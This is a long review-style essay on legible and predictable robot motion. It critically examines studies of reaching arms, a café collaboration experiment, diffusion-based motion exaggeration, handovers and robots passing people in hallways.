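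*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) applies similar ideas to a wheeled robot that delivers orders in a restaurant. Its planner assumes that a customer can see 120 degrees around the direction she is facing. It tries to keep the robot within that range and ignores any stretch of the route outside it. In an online study, 132 people watched the route in segments, in videos of a simulated restaurant seen from a customer's position, and said which of two customers the robot was approaching. The legible route produced more correct answers than the ordinary one in the first and second quarters (p < .0001 for both), but not in the third, presumably because the ordinary route had also become clear by then.

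This planner can also exaggerate too much. It penalises the robot for heading in the direction it would take to reach another customer, and Amirian and colleagues warn that this can make the robot zig-zag. Like Dragan and Srinivasa, they leave open how to balance clarity and efficiency.

### Do the formulas agree with people?

All of these planners depend on a formula to score how clear a path is. Wallkotter and colleagues compared ten such formulas, which gives some idea of how far to trust them. In the first part of the study, a real robot arm followed eight handmade paths towards one of three objects. The researchers showed 640 people, about 80 per path, the first 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the path. For most formulas, the scores correlated with the share of correct guesses at a strength of around 0.5.

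The formulas built for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error, had negative correlations. They subtract points for path length, and people guess better when they have seen more of the path. Excerpt length probably affects the other correlations too, since a formula can do well just by scoring longer excerpts higher. That makes 0.5 an unreliable measure of how well a formula picks the clearer of two complete paths. The formula with the highest correlation uses people's own guesses as an input, so it is accurate but doesn't save the work of asking people.

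In the second part, 102 people watched two simulated reaches, each stopped halfway, from one of three camera angles. The angle changed how often they guessed correctly. Most of the formulas ignore the angle, so they gave each reach the same score from all three. Dragan's formula gave the straighter reach a higher legibility score, but people found the other one easier, so the formula's correlation was negative. That result rests on a single comparison because there were only two reaches. The version by Nikolaidis and colleagues accounts for the angle and had a positive correlation. Its correlation was still lower than those of several formulas that ignore the angle, apparently because it is built on Dragan's formula.

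### Exaggeration as a setting

Some newer systems use diffusion models to learn from examples how to exaggerate. Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser*, trained one on recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control towards one of two blocks. The recordings included different ways of reaching the same block, some with a wide swing. The program produces a motion by refining random noise in steps. At each step, it computes one correction that would make the draft more like a reach for the target and another that would make it more like a reach for the other block. It then shifts the draft in the direction of the first correction and away from the direction of the second.

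A stronger push gives a more exaggerated reach, so the push's strength works much like β. Bronars and colleagues found that the push has to weaken as the reach goes on, or the arm fails at its task too often.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, made the amount of exaggeration a setting that runs from −1 for ambiguous motion, through 0 for predictable motion, to 1 for the most legible. To train the system, they generated a wide variety of smooth curves from the start to the goal that strayed from the straight line in many different places. They scored each curve with a simplified goal inference based only on how near each point is to the possible goals, with more weight on early points. Then they ranked the curves and used the ranks as labels between −1 and 1. One diffusion model learned to draw a path for a given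 label, and a second learned to turn that path into robot movements.

In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, the system at its most legible setting did about as well as Legibility Diffuser. On a score based on distance from the wrong block, for instance, it got 3.88 for one target, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion model. When Shi and colleagues raised the setting from −1 to 1, their own legibility score improved smoothly.

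A label near 0 means only that a curve fell in the middle of the ranking, which doesn't measure whether anyone would expect that curve. The goal inference behind the ranking also can't conclude that the robot is heading for neither goal. The system avoids very strange paths mainly because Shi and colleagues kept the training curves within fixed bounds, so the choice of examples takes the place of the trust region.

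A designer might not want to choose the amount of exaggeration for every scene. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a system that exaggerates only when the scene is ambiguous. The system draws an ellipse over the area between the hand and the target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the system uses a module trained on the most legible fifth of the examples. Otherwise it uses one trained on the most efficient fifth.

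The researchers compared this system with their own reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser in simulated reaches for a block. They scaled the scores so that most fell between 0 and 1. In ambiguous scenes, the new system scored lower than Legibility Diffuser for keeping away from the wrong block (0.70 against 0.89) but higher for efficiency (0.43 against 0.13). In clear scenes, it scored 0.80 for efficiency, while Legibility Diffuser scored 0.31. The new system also worked on a real arm, although it took about five seconds to compute a motion.

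None of this work involved human observers. Bronars and colleagues measured legibility with a formula, and the papers on the two later systems leave tests with people to future work. Without those tests, the scores are hard to interpret, because a score for keeping away from the wrong object rises as the swing gets wider. In the two-bottle example, the hand would score better at (8, 3) than at (2, 3).

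## Filling tea orders with a robot

In most of the experiments so far, people only watched a hand move and guessed where it was going. Someone who works with a robot has to act on her guess, and even if she guesses early, she may wait to act until she is sure. A path that helps people guess early might therefore not speed up her work.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested this in a pretend café. A two-armed mobile robot fetched a coloured cup, and a person gathered the ingredients for that cup from colour-coded bins. Both put their items on a tray and went on to the next order. The 18 participants, only five of whom had a technical background, could not start gathering ingredients until they had worked out which cup the robot was reaching for.

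### Why only the third order was a test

Each round had four orders and four cups, two at the front and two at the back. People knew that the robot would take the front cups first. On the second and fourth orders, only one cup was left in the row, so people had nothing to infer. On the first order, the robot could reach for either front cup, but the two stood so far apart that a straight reach soon made the target clear.

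The third order was the ambiguous one, because the back cups were closer together and further from the robot. By then, people had also watched the robot fill two orders, so its motion surprised them less.

Each participant did the round three times, once with each of three motion planners. The functional planner linked random arm positions until they formed a path to the cup, then removed some of the detours. The predictable planner looked for the most efficient path by minimizing squared speed. The legible planner used the search that bends a path away from the other goal. The researchers balanced the order of the planners across participants, who were told only that they were trying three "programs".

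Coordination time ran from the start of the robot's motion until the person named the right cup aloud or began reaching for the right ingredients, whichever came first. Total task time ran until the last ingredient touched the tray.

### Sooner to understand, but not clearly sooner to finish

On the third order, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. Functional motion was much slower than either. On the first order, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the theory predicts for cups that are far apart.

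The gain mostly disappeared in the total task time. Functional motion was again clearly the slowest, but the difference between legible and predictable motion was not significant (p = .27). Videos showed that some people who saw the legible motion identified the right cup early and started gathering ingredients, but then looked back at the robot to check because they were not sure.

That p-value may understate the evidence for legible motion. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with it than with predictable motion, and a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time if the two were equal. The published test statistics look like they come from an analysis that treats the 54 trials as coming from 54 different people, which loses much of the benefit of having everyone try all three motions. Most people probably did finish a little sooner with legible motion, but the time saved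 was small compared with the differences between people.

Even if people had clearly saved time, the tea wouldn't have been ready any earlier. The robot took longer to do its part than people took to do theirs, and the researchers gave all the robot's paths the same duration. Understanding the robot's goal early speeds up the whole job only when the person's part is what delays it.

### What people preferred

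Twelve of the 18 people preferred the legible motion. Dragan and colleagues combined that choice with two others, which program was easiest and which people felt fastest with, and legible motion scored significantly higher than predictable motion (p < .01). More extroverted people were less likely to prefer legible motion (r = −.49), though it saved them as much time as it saved others. With so few people and so many measures, this correlation may be a coincidence.

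The rating scales were less sensitive. People rated the functional motion lower on every scale, including fluency, trust and safety, but none of the scales reliably separated legible from predictable motion. One reason may be that ratings for predictable motion were already close to the maximum, so legible motion could not score much higher. When people were asked whether it was easy to predict what the robot was reaching for, they gave the predictable motion an average of 6 out of 7 and the legible motion 6.61.

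The functional motion bothered people less than the researchers had expected. A few leaned away from the arm, but people generally did their part of the task while it was still moving. Their main complaint was that they couldn't tell which cup it was reaching for. Some saw a purpose in the motion's randomness. One person thought the robot was searching before it chose, and another felt tricked, although the functional planner had no model of an observer and so couldn't have been trying to trick anyone.

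### Weak points in the design

The functional planner produces a different path each time, so Dragan and colleagues generated a small set of paths for each reach and used the one with the lowest legibility score. The large gap between functional motion and the other two therefore shows how much a poor path can harm coordination, and an average one would presumably harm it less. This choice has little bearing on the more interesting comparison, between legible and predictable motion.

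In the practice round, the robot moved predictably, partly so that people would come to expect predictable motion. If anything, this should have favored predictable motion in the study, which makes the 33% result more impressive. The study therefore measured how people respond to legible motion when it is fairly new to them. Dragan and colleagues left open whether people would come to expect legible motion after working with the robot for weeks.

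Every path took the same amount of time, which made the comparison fair in one respect but also favored the legible paths. A legible path is longer, so the hand has to move faster to finish on time. A robot already at its speed limit would need extra time to follow the bend, and the person would lose some of their head start.

The robot also ignored what the person did. This kept the task repeatable, but it means the result applies to tasks where the robot leads and the person follows. In a real café, a robot could notice that someone was reaching for the wrong ingredients, or let the person choose first and then fetch the matching cup.

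The comparison used 18 people, one ambiguous arrangement of cups and one trial per person with each motion. Seventeen out of 18 is hard to attribute to chance, so the effect on coordination time was probably real for that arrangement. It is much less certain how far the effect extends to other tasks. The cups also came in the same order in all three rounds, and one participant noticed. That person saw the functional motion last and, by then, knew the goal without needing a legible path, so they barely needed to look at the motion.

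### "That's what I expected"

The questionnaire also asked how well each motion matched what people would have expected if they had known which cup the robot was reaching for. People tended to rate the legible motion higher, even though the predictable motion should have scored much higher on this question. Their ratings for matching expectations correlated at r = .91 with their ratings for making the goal clear. Some described the legible motion as direct or efficient. Some remembered the predictable motion as inefficient, or wrongly recalled that it had headed for the other cup at first.

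Dragan and colleagues call this rationalization. A motion that makes the job easier feels natural afterwards, and people conclude that they would have expected it all along. To check this, the researchers ran an online follow-up with 16 people who were not filling tea orders. They saw a motion from the practice round, imagined how the robot would move in the ambiguous situation, and then watched the predictable and legible motions. They chose the predictable one about 70% of the time.

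The explanation is plausible, but the correlation supports it less than it appears to. The correlation covers all 54 sets of ratings, including those for the functional motion, which people rated low on both scales. Those low ratings alone would produce a high correlation, even if people had told the other two motions apart perfectly. The better evidence is that the predictable motion did not get the highest ratings for predictability and that some people misremembered where it had gone.

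The follow-up's p-value of .0251 is exactly what a one-sided test gives for 22 choices out of 32, so each person probably chose twice, and two choices by the same person aren't independent evidence. Besides having no task, people in the follow-up watched videos instead of a real arm and picked between two motions instead of rating each one. Any of these differences from the café might have helped them notice which path was straighter.

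Researchers should be careful with questionnaires that people fill in after working with a robot. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer expects beforehand, but a rating given afterwards seems to measure partly how well the work went. To find out what people expect, researchers have to ask them before the robot moves, as in the 2013 online study, where people drew the path they imagined.

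People also credit robots with consideration that the robots don't have. In *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces*, LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues (2021) had 84 people sort coloured blocks at a table while a Baxter robot sorted its own. Nineteen of them wrongly believed that the robot sensed where they were and worked around them. Thirteen of those 19 also reported having to work around the robot. Answers like these are poor evidence of what a robot did, though they may be good evidence of how pleasant it is to work with.

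### Pouring into the same bin

The café study is still the standard reference. *Physical AI*, a review from October 2026, cites it as evidence that motion design affects collaboration even when every motion completes the immediate task. Later researchers have mostly tried legible motion in other tasks, so their results are better evidence of how widely the benefit applies than of whether the original result was right.

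*Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, is the most similar in approach. A person and a robot each picked up a cup. The robot then chose one of two bins to empty its cup into, and the person had to pour into the same one. Eighteen students did this with predictable and with legible robot motion. In half of the rounds, the robot also tracked the person's hand to guess early which cup she was taking.

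The pattern was nearly the reverse of the one in the café. The effect of legible motion on how soon people started moving towards the right bin fell short of significance (p < .09), and it had no significant effect on how long they then took to start pouring. But people rated fluency, the robot's contribution and its capability significantly higher with legible motion. Fourteen of the 18 thought one of the four versions of the robot was clearly the best, and 11 of those 14 named a version with legible motion.

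Chang and colleagues noticed that many people timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's rather than trying to be quick. Measuring the time until a person begins to act therefore can't separate people who are still unsure from those who know the answer and are waiting politely. In the café study, researchers had partly avoided this problem by asking people to name the cup aloud.

### Three people waiting for water

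An observer may also need to know that a robot is *not* coming to her. In *“Me and You Together” Movement Impact in Multi-user Collaboration Tasks* (2017), Faria, Silva and colleagues had a Baxter robot pour water for 33 people in groups of three. Each person held a cup, worked out whether the robot was about to fill it, and either helped or moved the cup slightly out of the way. The robot used predictable motion, legible motion or a hybrid that chose between the two based on where the cups were.

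| Motion | Median time to realise "it's for me" | Median time to realise "it's for someone else" | Movements that misled people, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 |
| Hybrid | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | 0 |

People were not significantly faster at recognising that the robot was coming to them with legible motion than with predictable motion. They seemed about a second faster at recognising that it was not coming to them, but this difference was not significant either. With the hybrid motion, they were significantly faster at both than with either of the other motions. The differences in the number of misleading movements were not significant. When Faria and colleagues asked which motion was least confusing, the answers split almost evenly, with nine people choosing the predictable motion, which had misled people most often.

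Some of these times don't measure how clear the motion was. The last person in each group already knew it was her turn, and the researchers entered 8.5 seconds, the length of a full movement, for anyone involved in a mistake. They also randomized the order of the three motions for each group, but with only 11 groups, the hybrid may still have come late more often than the others and benefited from practice.

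Still, the hybrid's advantage makes sense, because a wide swing away from one person's cup can look like a reach for someone else's. When Faria and colleagues tried different arrangements, people found legible movements more confusing than predictable ones if the possible targets were less than 50 centimetres apart. This seems to contradict Dragan and Srinivasa, who call for exaggeration when goals are close together. But the café had only two cups, with free space on either side, while at a table with three people that space may contain somebody else's cup.

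### When people can afford to wait

Inferring a robot's goal early helps people little if they have no reason to act early. This may explain the clearest null result, reported in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people each supervised 64 placements by a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push it back on course whenever they saw fit. For some people the arm moved predictably, for others legibly, and for others it set off towards a hole it wasn't going to use. It was heading for the right place in either 25% or 75% of the placements.

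The researchers expected people to correct the arm earlier when it moved legibly, since they could see sooner where it was going, but found no evidence of this. With the more reliable arm, the first correction came after 13.6 seconds on average for legible motion and 13.5 for predictable motion. With the less reliable arm, the averages were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds. Legible motion also didn't make people significantly better at telling which placements would fail.

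The arm's reliability made much more difference. People failed to correct 11% of the unreliable arm's mistakes but only 3% of the reliable arm's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

Most people let the arm travel nearly all the way before they touched it. With the unreliable arm, less than 5% of the path was left on average when they stepped in, whether the motion was legible or predictable. They could apparently still put the shape in the right hole at that point, so they lost little by waiting. Also, half of the planned mistakes were near misses, in which the arm was going to put the shape down close to the correct hole. A swing that shows which hole the arm is heading for gives people little warning of a near miss. Each of the six groups had only 10 people, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge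 that they may have missed a real effect.

In *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent*, the Baxter robot used a light or a small movement to signal which arm it was about to use. How well people noticed and understood these signals explained almost none of the variation in how fast they finished (R² = .002). The robot signaled before it moved rather than through a legible path, but the result fits the same pattern. People still had to sort their own blocks, even when they knew which arm would move next.

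Legible motion can slow people down at first. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) recruited 40 students who had never worked with a robot. The students screwed nuts onto bolts while an arm removed blocks from the same table. To make its motion legible, the arm first lined up with the column its block was in. This had no significant effect on the students' comfort (p = .57), but they felt much less comfortable when the arm worked in the area where their hands were.

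In the first few rounds, people stopped work considerably more often or for longer when the legible motion was slow than when it was fast. With predictable motion, speed made little difference. Howell and colleagues think the slow, indirect path may have puzzled people and made them pause to work out what the arm was doing. The team had designed the legible paths by hand and assumed people would find them clear, so the result may apply only to paths of that kind. People could also tighten a nut without knowing which block the arm was reaching for.

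### Evidence from handovers

More recent work supports the idea that early information helps when a person's next movement depends on it. In Keenan and Dessing's *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025), people in virtual reality used a hand-held grabber to take a small peg from a robot arm. One experiment, with 24 people, varied how early participants could see which way round the peg would be at the handover. They performed better when they could see this earlier.

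Keenan and Dessing also compared ways of speeding up and slowing down. Smooth motion helped, seemingly because the robot slowed gently at the end, when the person has to meet the peg, rather than because the motion generally resembled human movement. Dragan's legibility score gives the end of a motion almost no weight, so a planner for handovers would have to make the start of the motion legible and also slow the robot gently at the end.

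### When a predictable reach is enough

Predictable motion is enough when the person already knows the goal or will recognise it in time without help. This was true for three of the four café orders. Only one cup was left for two of them, and the cups stood far apart for the first order. A café owner could therefore solve much of the problem by spreading the cups out, without changing the robot's software.

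Dragan and colleagues recommend predictable motion where people work close to a robot but don't have to coordinate with it, because an odd path might startle them. They think functional motion may be enough for repetitive factory work in which roles are fixed and nobody stands close to the robot. At least with a quadratic cost function like theirs, planning legible motion takes no longer than planning predictable motion, so computing time is no reason to avoid it.

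Faria and colleagues add that the robot should also reach directly when other cups closely surround the target, or when they stand on the side the arm is coming from. The person might benefit from more information in those cases, but a wider path is a poor way to provide it.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot's motion become more predictable as uncertainty grows, and that the robot give way or ask when motion can't settle an ambiguity. The café study didn't include a robot that talks, and its researchers left it to later work to determine when a robot should speak instead of exaggerating its motion. Because the two cups were different colours, naming the colour might well have worked better than any path.

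## Passing a robot in a hallway

A person walking down a corridor towards a robot needs to know the passing side, meaning whether they will pass each other on the left or the right. She gets closer to the robot with every step, whereas someone waiting for a robot to pick up a cup can stand still until they know which one it will take. Knowing the robot's destination helps the person in the corridor very little, because a delivery robot coming towards her is going somewhere behind her, and her next step is the same whether that is the lift or the post room.

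In the café, the robot had already chosen a cup, and the person only had to work out which one. When a robot and a person meet in a corridor, they can pass on either side as long as they both settle on the same one, and each may be adjusting to the other at the same moment.

### How two walkers end up on the same side

Two people walking toward each other sometimes step to the same side, then both switch and block each other again. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) simulates this dance. Each simulated walker plans its own path and estimates the probabilities that the other will go straight, pass on the left or pass on the right. If its plan is too risky given those probabilities, the walker makes a new one. Siebinga ran each scenario 100 times and counted a run as a dance if both walkers picked a side and then changed it at least once.

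Identical walkers danced in 6 runs when they met exactly head-on, and in none when they started slightly to either side of the centre line. There were 3 dances when both walkers expected to pass on the same customary side. When their expectations clashed, there were 26 dances, and 25 runs ended in a collision. The model probably exaggerates the collisions, because the walkers could not wave or speak to each other. The difference between 3 and 6 could be chance, so the model is better evidence that clashing customs do harm than that a shared custom helps. Siebinga had no recordings of real dances to check the model against.

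Spontaneous mutual hesitation is hard to observe in experiments. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, had 45 pairs of people walk straight toward each other. So few pairs hesitated that the researchers had to add trials in which screens told both people which way to go. Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015), in *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, observed hesitation among 17 pairs by comparing trials in which people chose which side to pass on with a task that fixed the side in advance.

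People passing each other have many cues to where the other is going. According to research reviewed by Sato and colleagues, walkers tend to look first towards where they are about to go, and others tend to pass on the opposite side from that gaze. The shoulders also turn about a tenth of a second before the walking direction changes. A wheeled robot has no shoulders, and unless its designers add lights or sounds, people can judge where it is going only from its path.

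### Why signalling the destination adds nothing

Planners for legible mobile robots have mostly signalled the robot's destination. That suits a restaurant robot such as Legibot, because seated customers want to know whose order is coming. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that signalling the destination achieves nothing in a corridor. A corridor has two ends, and an efficient path to one would make no sense as a path to the other. The path that best matches the observer's expectation therefore also best reveals the destination, so legible and predictable motion are the same.

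The formula for the two bottles also shows that exaggerated sideways motion is weaker evidence of which end of a corridor the robot is heading for than driving the same distance straight. Suppose the robot starts at one end of a corridor 5.8 metres long, the observer considers both ends equally likely as its goal, and path length is the cost. After the robot has driven 1.12 metres straight ahead, the probability that its goal is the far end is about 0.90. If it covers the same distance diagonally, going 1 metre forward and half a metre sideways, the probability is about 0.89. But the straight path doesn't show someone walking down the same line which side the robot will take.

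For the robot to signal which side it will take, its planner has to treat the sides as goals, for example by placing an imaginary target on each side of the corridor's end. The problem is then the same as with the two bottles, and the robot can solve it the same way, by swinging towards one target.

Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023), in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, define the goals relative to the person instead. They draw a line through her position, across the robot's route, and divide it into three parts for passing on the left, passing on the right and colliding. The line moves with her. The planner can give the customary side a higher prior, and it exaggerates the robot's motion mainly while the side is unclear. Once the probabilities of left and right differ by 50 percentage points, the robot takes the path that an observer would expect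 for the more probable side. This is a neater way to limit exaggeration than a fixed trust region, although they tested it only with simulated pedestrians.

### Five controllers for one robot

Goyal and colleagues compared five controllers on the same robot, all built on model predictive control. Twenty times a second, the robot scores 250 possible paths over the next three seconds and uses them to choose its next movement. It predicts where the person will be by assuming she will keep her current speed and direction. Every controller scores paths on progress and collision avoidance, and four add a reward for communicating something.

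The *destination* controller is rewarded for making one end of the hallway look more likely to be the robot's goal. The *fixed side* controller is rewarded for making one passing side look more likely. The researchers assigned that side at random, and the robot kept it for the whole encounter. Both controllers give early movements the most weight, with the first step of the plan counting ten times as much as the last.

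The *adaptive side* controller can change the side it signals during the encounter. It uses goal inference to estimate from the person's path which side she is heading for, then signals the other side. The fourth controller, *social momentum*, reinforces the passing side already emerging from both parties' movements. With *no signalling*, the robot only makes progress and avoids collisions.

### Social momentum

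*Social Momentum* (Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, 2018) introduced a method for robots moving among several people. The robot uses everyone's recent movements to estimate how they are likely to avoid each other, then chooses a movement that reinforces those expectations.

It does this by measuring angular momentum, the amount of turning in a system. If a robot and a person are about to pass, an imaginary line joining them will swing round as they go by, clockwise if each has the other on the right and anticlockwise if each has the other on the left. The sign of the angular momentum therefore gives the passing side, and its size indicates how firmly their movements have settled on that side. If the two count equally, it works out as

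L = ½ (Δx · Δv_y − Δy · Δv_x)

where Δx and Δy are the robot's position minus the person's, and Δv_x and Δv_y are the robot's velocity minus hers.

For example, suppose a robot drives up a hallway at 0.33 metres per second, and a person 4 metres ahead walks towards it at 1.1 metres per second. If she is directly in line with the robot, L is zero and neither passing side is favoured yet. If she is half a metre to the robot's right, L is −0.36, which means they are on course to pass clockwise. If the robot also drifts left at 10 centimetres per second, L becomes −0.56. The drift makes the same passing side more definite, which the controller rewards.

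*Social Momentum* reports that, in simulation, its method left the paths of robots and people less entangled than common alternatives did, and a user study suggested that observers find less entangled paths easier to interpret. Bastarache and colleagues later compared the method with their own in simulation. A robot using Social Momentum showed early which side it would pass on when it was on a collision course, but it also took needless detours when it was not.

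### Stickers at both ends of the hallway

Goyal and colleagues ran the first of their two experiments in a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, built from room dividers in a laboratory. The 45 participants, mostly in their early twenties and fairly familiar with robots, pretended to be factory inspectors. They walked from end to end six times, putting a coloured sticker on a pad each time, while a robot drove the other way at 0.33 metres per second. A gong signalled when to set off, so that they met the robot head-on every time. Each participant did this with all five controllers, in a balanced order.

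At each moment, the researchers calculated how close the centres of the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once this predicted distance reached 0.8 metres and stayed at least that large. The table shows how long before the closest approach this happened (longer is better), how much of the avoiding the robot did, and people's ratings from 1 to 9.

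| Controller | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No signalling | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People walked at about 1.1 metres per second, so they and the robot approached each other at about 1.4 metres per second. With social momentum, they were typically still over 2 metres apart when the conflict was resolved, compared with about 40 centimetres with no signalling and just over 10 centimetres with destination signalling. Conflicts were resolved significantly earlier with social momentum than with the two other controllers that signal a side, and significantly earlier with those two than with no signalling or destination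 signalling.

People also walked more smoothly when the robot signalled a side. Their average acceleration, a measure of how abruptly they changed speed and direction, was significantly lower with each of the three side-signalling controllers than with destination signalling or no signalling. It did not differ significantly among those three.

The competence ratings follow a different pattern, with social momentum and the adaptive side scoring significantly higher than the other three controllers. The fixed side scored exactly the same as no signalling. It also made people significantly more uncomfortable than the adaptive side did. One person complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

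Destination signalling did worst on nearly every measure, even though the researchers regard it as both legible and predictable in a corridor. The reward may explain this. People already knew that the robot was going to the other end, because it went there every time. The controller was still rewarded for heading straight there, which works against stepping aside, and people said that the robot ignored where they were. So the result shows that a robot can get in the way by signalling a destination people already know, not that knowing the destination harms them.

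### Did people understand the robot sooner?

After experiencing each controller, participants in Goyal and colleagues' study rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". Their ratings did not differ significantly between controllers.

This result is weaker evidence against legibility than it appears, because the question was badly suited to the hallway. "Where the robot wants to go" most naturally means its destination, which nobody had to infer. A question about the passing side might have produced a different answer, but the experiment provides no direct evidence that people inferred the side earlier with one controller than with another.

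After this null result, the researchers devised the conflict-resolution time as a substitute measure based on the recorded movements. They take a longer time to mean that the person worked out the robot's side sooner, but this doesn't follow, because the predicted gap also widens when the robot moves over and the person notices nothing. The measure also depends on how far apart people pass. A pair who agree early to pass 70 centimetres apart never reach the threshold. However, the controllers ranked in the same order when the researchers tried thresholds from 0.6 to 1 metre.

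The measure also favours social momentum in particular. When two parties are about to meet, the size of L is half their relative speed multiplied by the predicted gap between them. In the example above, the robot's drift to the left widened that gap from 50 to 78 centimetres. Because social momentum rewards large values of L, it rewards almost exactly what the conflict-resolution time measures, so it is not surprising that it came first. People's average acceleration is better evidence, since no controller rewarded it and the researchers had planned to use it from the start.

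Goyal and colleagues reasonably tuned each controller separately to get the behaviour they intended, but some of the differences may come from the tuning rather than the kind of intent the robot signalled. Mavrogiannis also helped to invent social momentum, one of the methods compared.

### Signalling or making room

People may like a robot that signals early which side it will take because they understand it, or simply because it gets out of their way. Adaptive controllers choose a side that suits the person and make that choice obvious, and the two adaptive controllers did more of the avoiding than the other controllers. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are hard to separate.

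The robot's fixed side was chosen at random, regardless of what the person wanted. Conflicts still ended almost a second earlier than with no signalling, and people walked more smoothly. If people had benefited only from a robot that accommodated them, a random side should have been no better than no signalling, and perhaps worse. So committing early to a side seems to help even when it is the wrong side half the time. However, people gave the robot credit for adapting to them.

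This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of signaling from the effect of making room. A robot that commits to a random side still moves out of the middle, and the fixed-side robot did 18% of the avoiding, compared with 14% for the one that didn't signal. To isolate the effect of the signal, an experiment would need two robots that leave equally wide gaps, with one moving over early and the other late.

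Custom also played a part, with the robot and the person passing on the customary side in 69% of encounters, far more often than chance would produce. The rate was higher for the two controllers with the most abrupt walking, at 81% with destination signalling and 76% with no signalling, so following the custom doesn't seem to explain why the other controllers did better. Those two controllers didn't signal a side, so people presumably fell back on habit, but they still passed late and awkwardly.

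With the fixed side, the figure was 51%, about what you would expect if the robot's randomly assigned side determined which side people took. If people had kept to their habit as firmly as they did with no signalling, it would have been nearer 76%. The robot's path apparently made many of them give up the side they would normally have taken.

### When people aren't paying attention

All of this assumes that the person is watching the robot, but people in corridors are often looking at their phones. Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, expects legible motion to be especially valuable when people are multitasking. Goyal and colleagues hypothesized the same for their second experiment because they thought distracted people would rely more on the robot to make the encounter easy.

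The formula doesn't clearly support the idea that legibility matters more to distracted people. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing every cost by a number, λ, which is larger for a more distracted observer and makes her less certain of the robot's goal. In the example of the two bottles, where λ is 1, the true goal had a probability of 0.58 with the straight path and 0.74 with the swing. If λ is 2, these fall to 0.54 and 0.63. The swing then raises the probability by 9 percentage points instead of 16, because the observer takes in less of it. Legibility could still matter more to distracted people, but only if we also assume that they are worse at avoiding the robot in other ways.

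Another 45 people did the sticker task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The three robot conditions were social momentum, the adaptive side and no signalling. The distraction worked, since people rated the mental demand at 8.6 out of 21, compared with 4.1 in the first experiment, and walked at 0.96 metres per second, compared with 1.11.

The distracted group still walked significantly more smoothly with social momentum than with no signalling. Average acceleration was also lower with the adaptive side, but not significantly. Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with social momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 with no signalling, and all the differences were significant. But the ratings no longer showed a difference between the controllers. People in the first experiment, who had nothing else to attend to, had rated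 the adaptive robots more competent, while the distracted group seems to have found all three about equally acceptable.

When Goyal and colleagues analysed both groups together, they found no evidence that distraction made any controller's advantage larger or smaller, so the hypothesis was not supported. In an exploratory analysis, social momentum seemed to help fast walkers most. Among distracted people, its advantage in acceleration was about twice as large at a fast pace as at a slow one, but the overall test for such a pattern was not significant, so a new experiment is needed to test it.

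People may benefit from a robot's motion without giving it any credit, since walking doesn't demand much awareness. In *Walking Without Awareness*, Harms, van Dijken and colleagues (2019) put a signboard on a pavement in Utrecht and interviewed 234 people who had just walked past it. More than half were unaware of it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted walkers respond to the robot similarly, through movements they see out of the corner of an eye.

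Some evidence suggests not relying on this. Sato and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Murakami and others in which people walked towards each other. Coordination got worse when people used a phone but not when they wore sunglasses, so they seem to need to see each other's bodies but not each other's eyes. A simpler explanation of the hallway result is that a distracted person walks more smoothly beside a robot that moves over because she has less avoiding to do, without needing to infer anything. The robot with no signalling did 20% of the avoiding in this experiment, up from 14% in the first, which suggests that even it had to make up for people who weren't looking.

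### Announcement, concession or push

Legibility was easy to define for a reaching arm because the goal an observer had to infer was set before the arm moved. An adaptive robot in a hallway may not choose a side to pass on until it has seen what the person does, and it may switch sides partway through. The planner by Bastarache and colleagues takes this flexibility furthest by repeatedly resetting the robot's intended side to whichever one an observer would find most likely, given the robot's path so far. The observer's inference is then correct partly because the robot adopts it, and her confidence in it is justified only if the robot keeps to that side.

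Passing on a fixed side is the clearest example of a robot announcing its intention, because it shows its choice early so that the person can plan around it. A robot that adapts is doing something more like yielding, since it looks for the side the person seems to want and takes the other. People probably liked the adaptive robot better for this reason, even though it didn't resolve conflicts any sooner.

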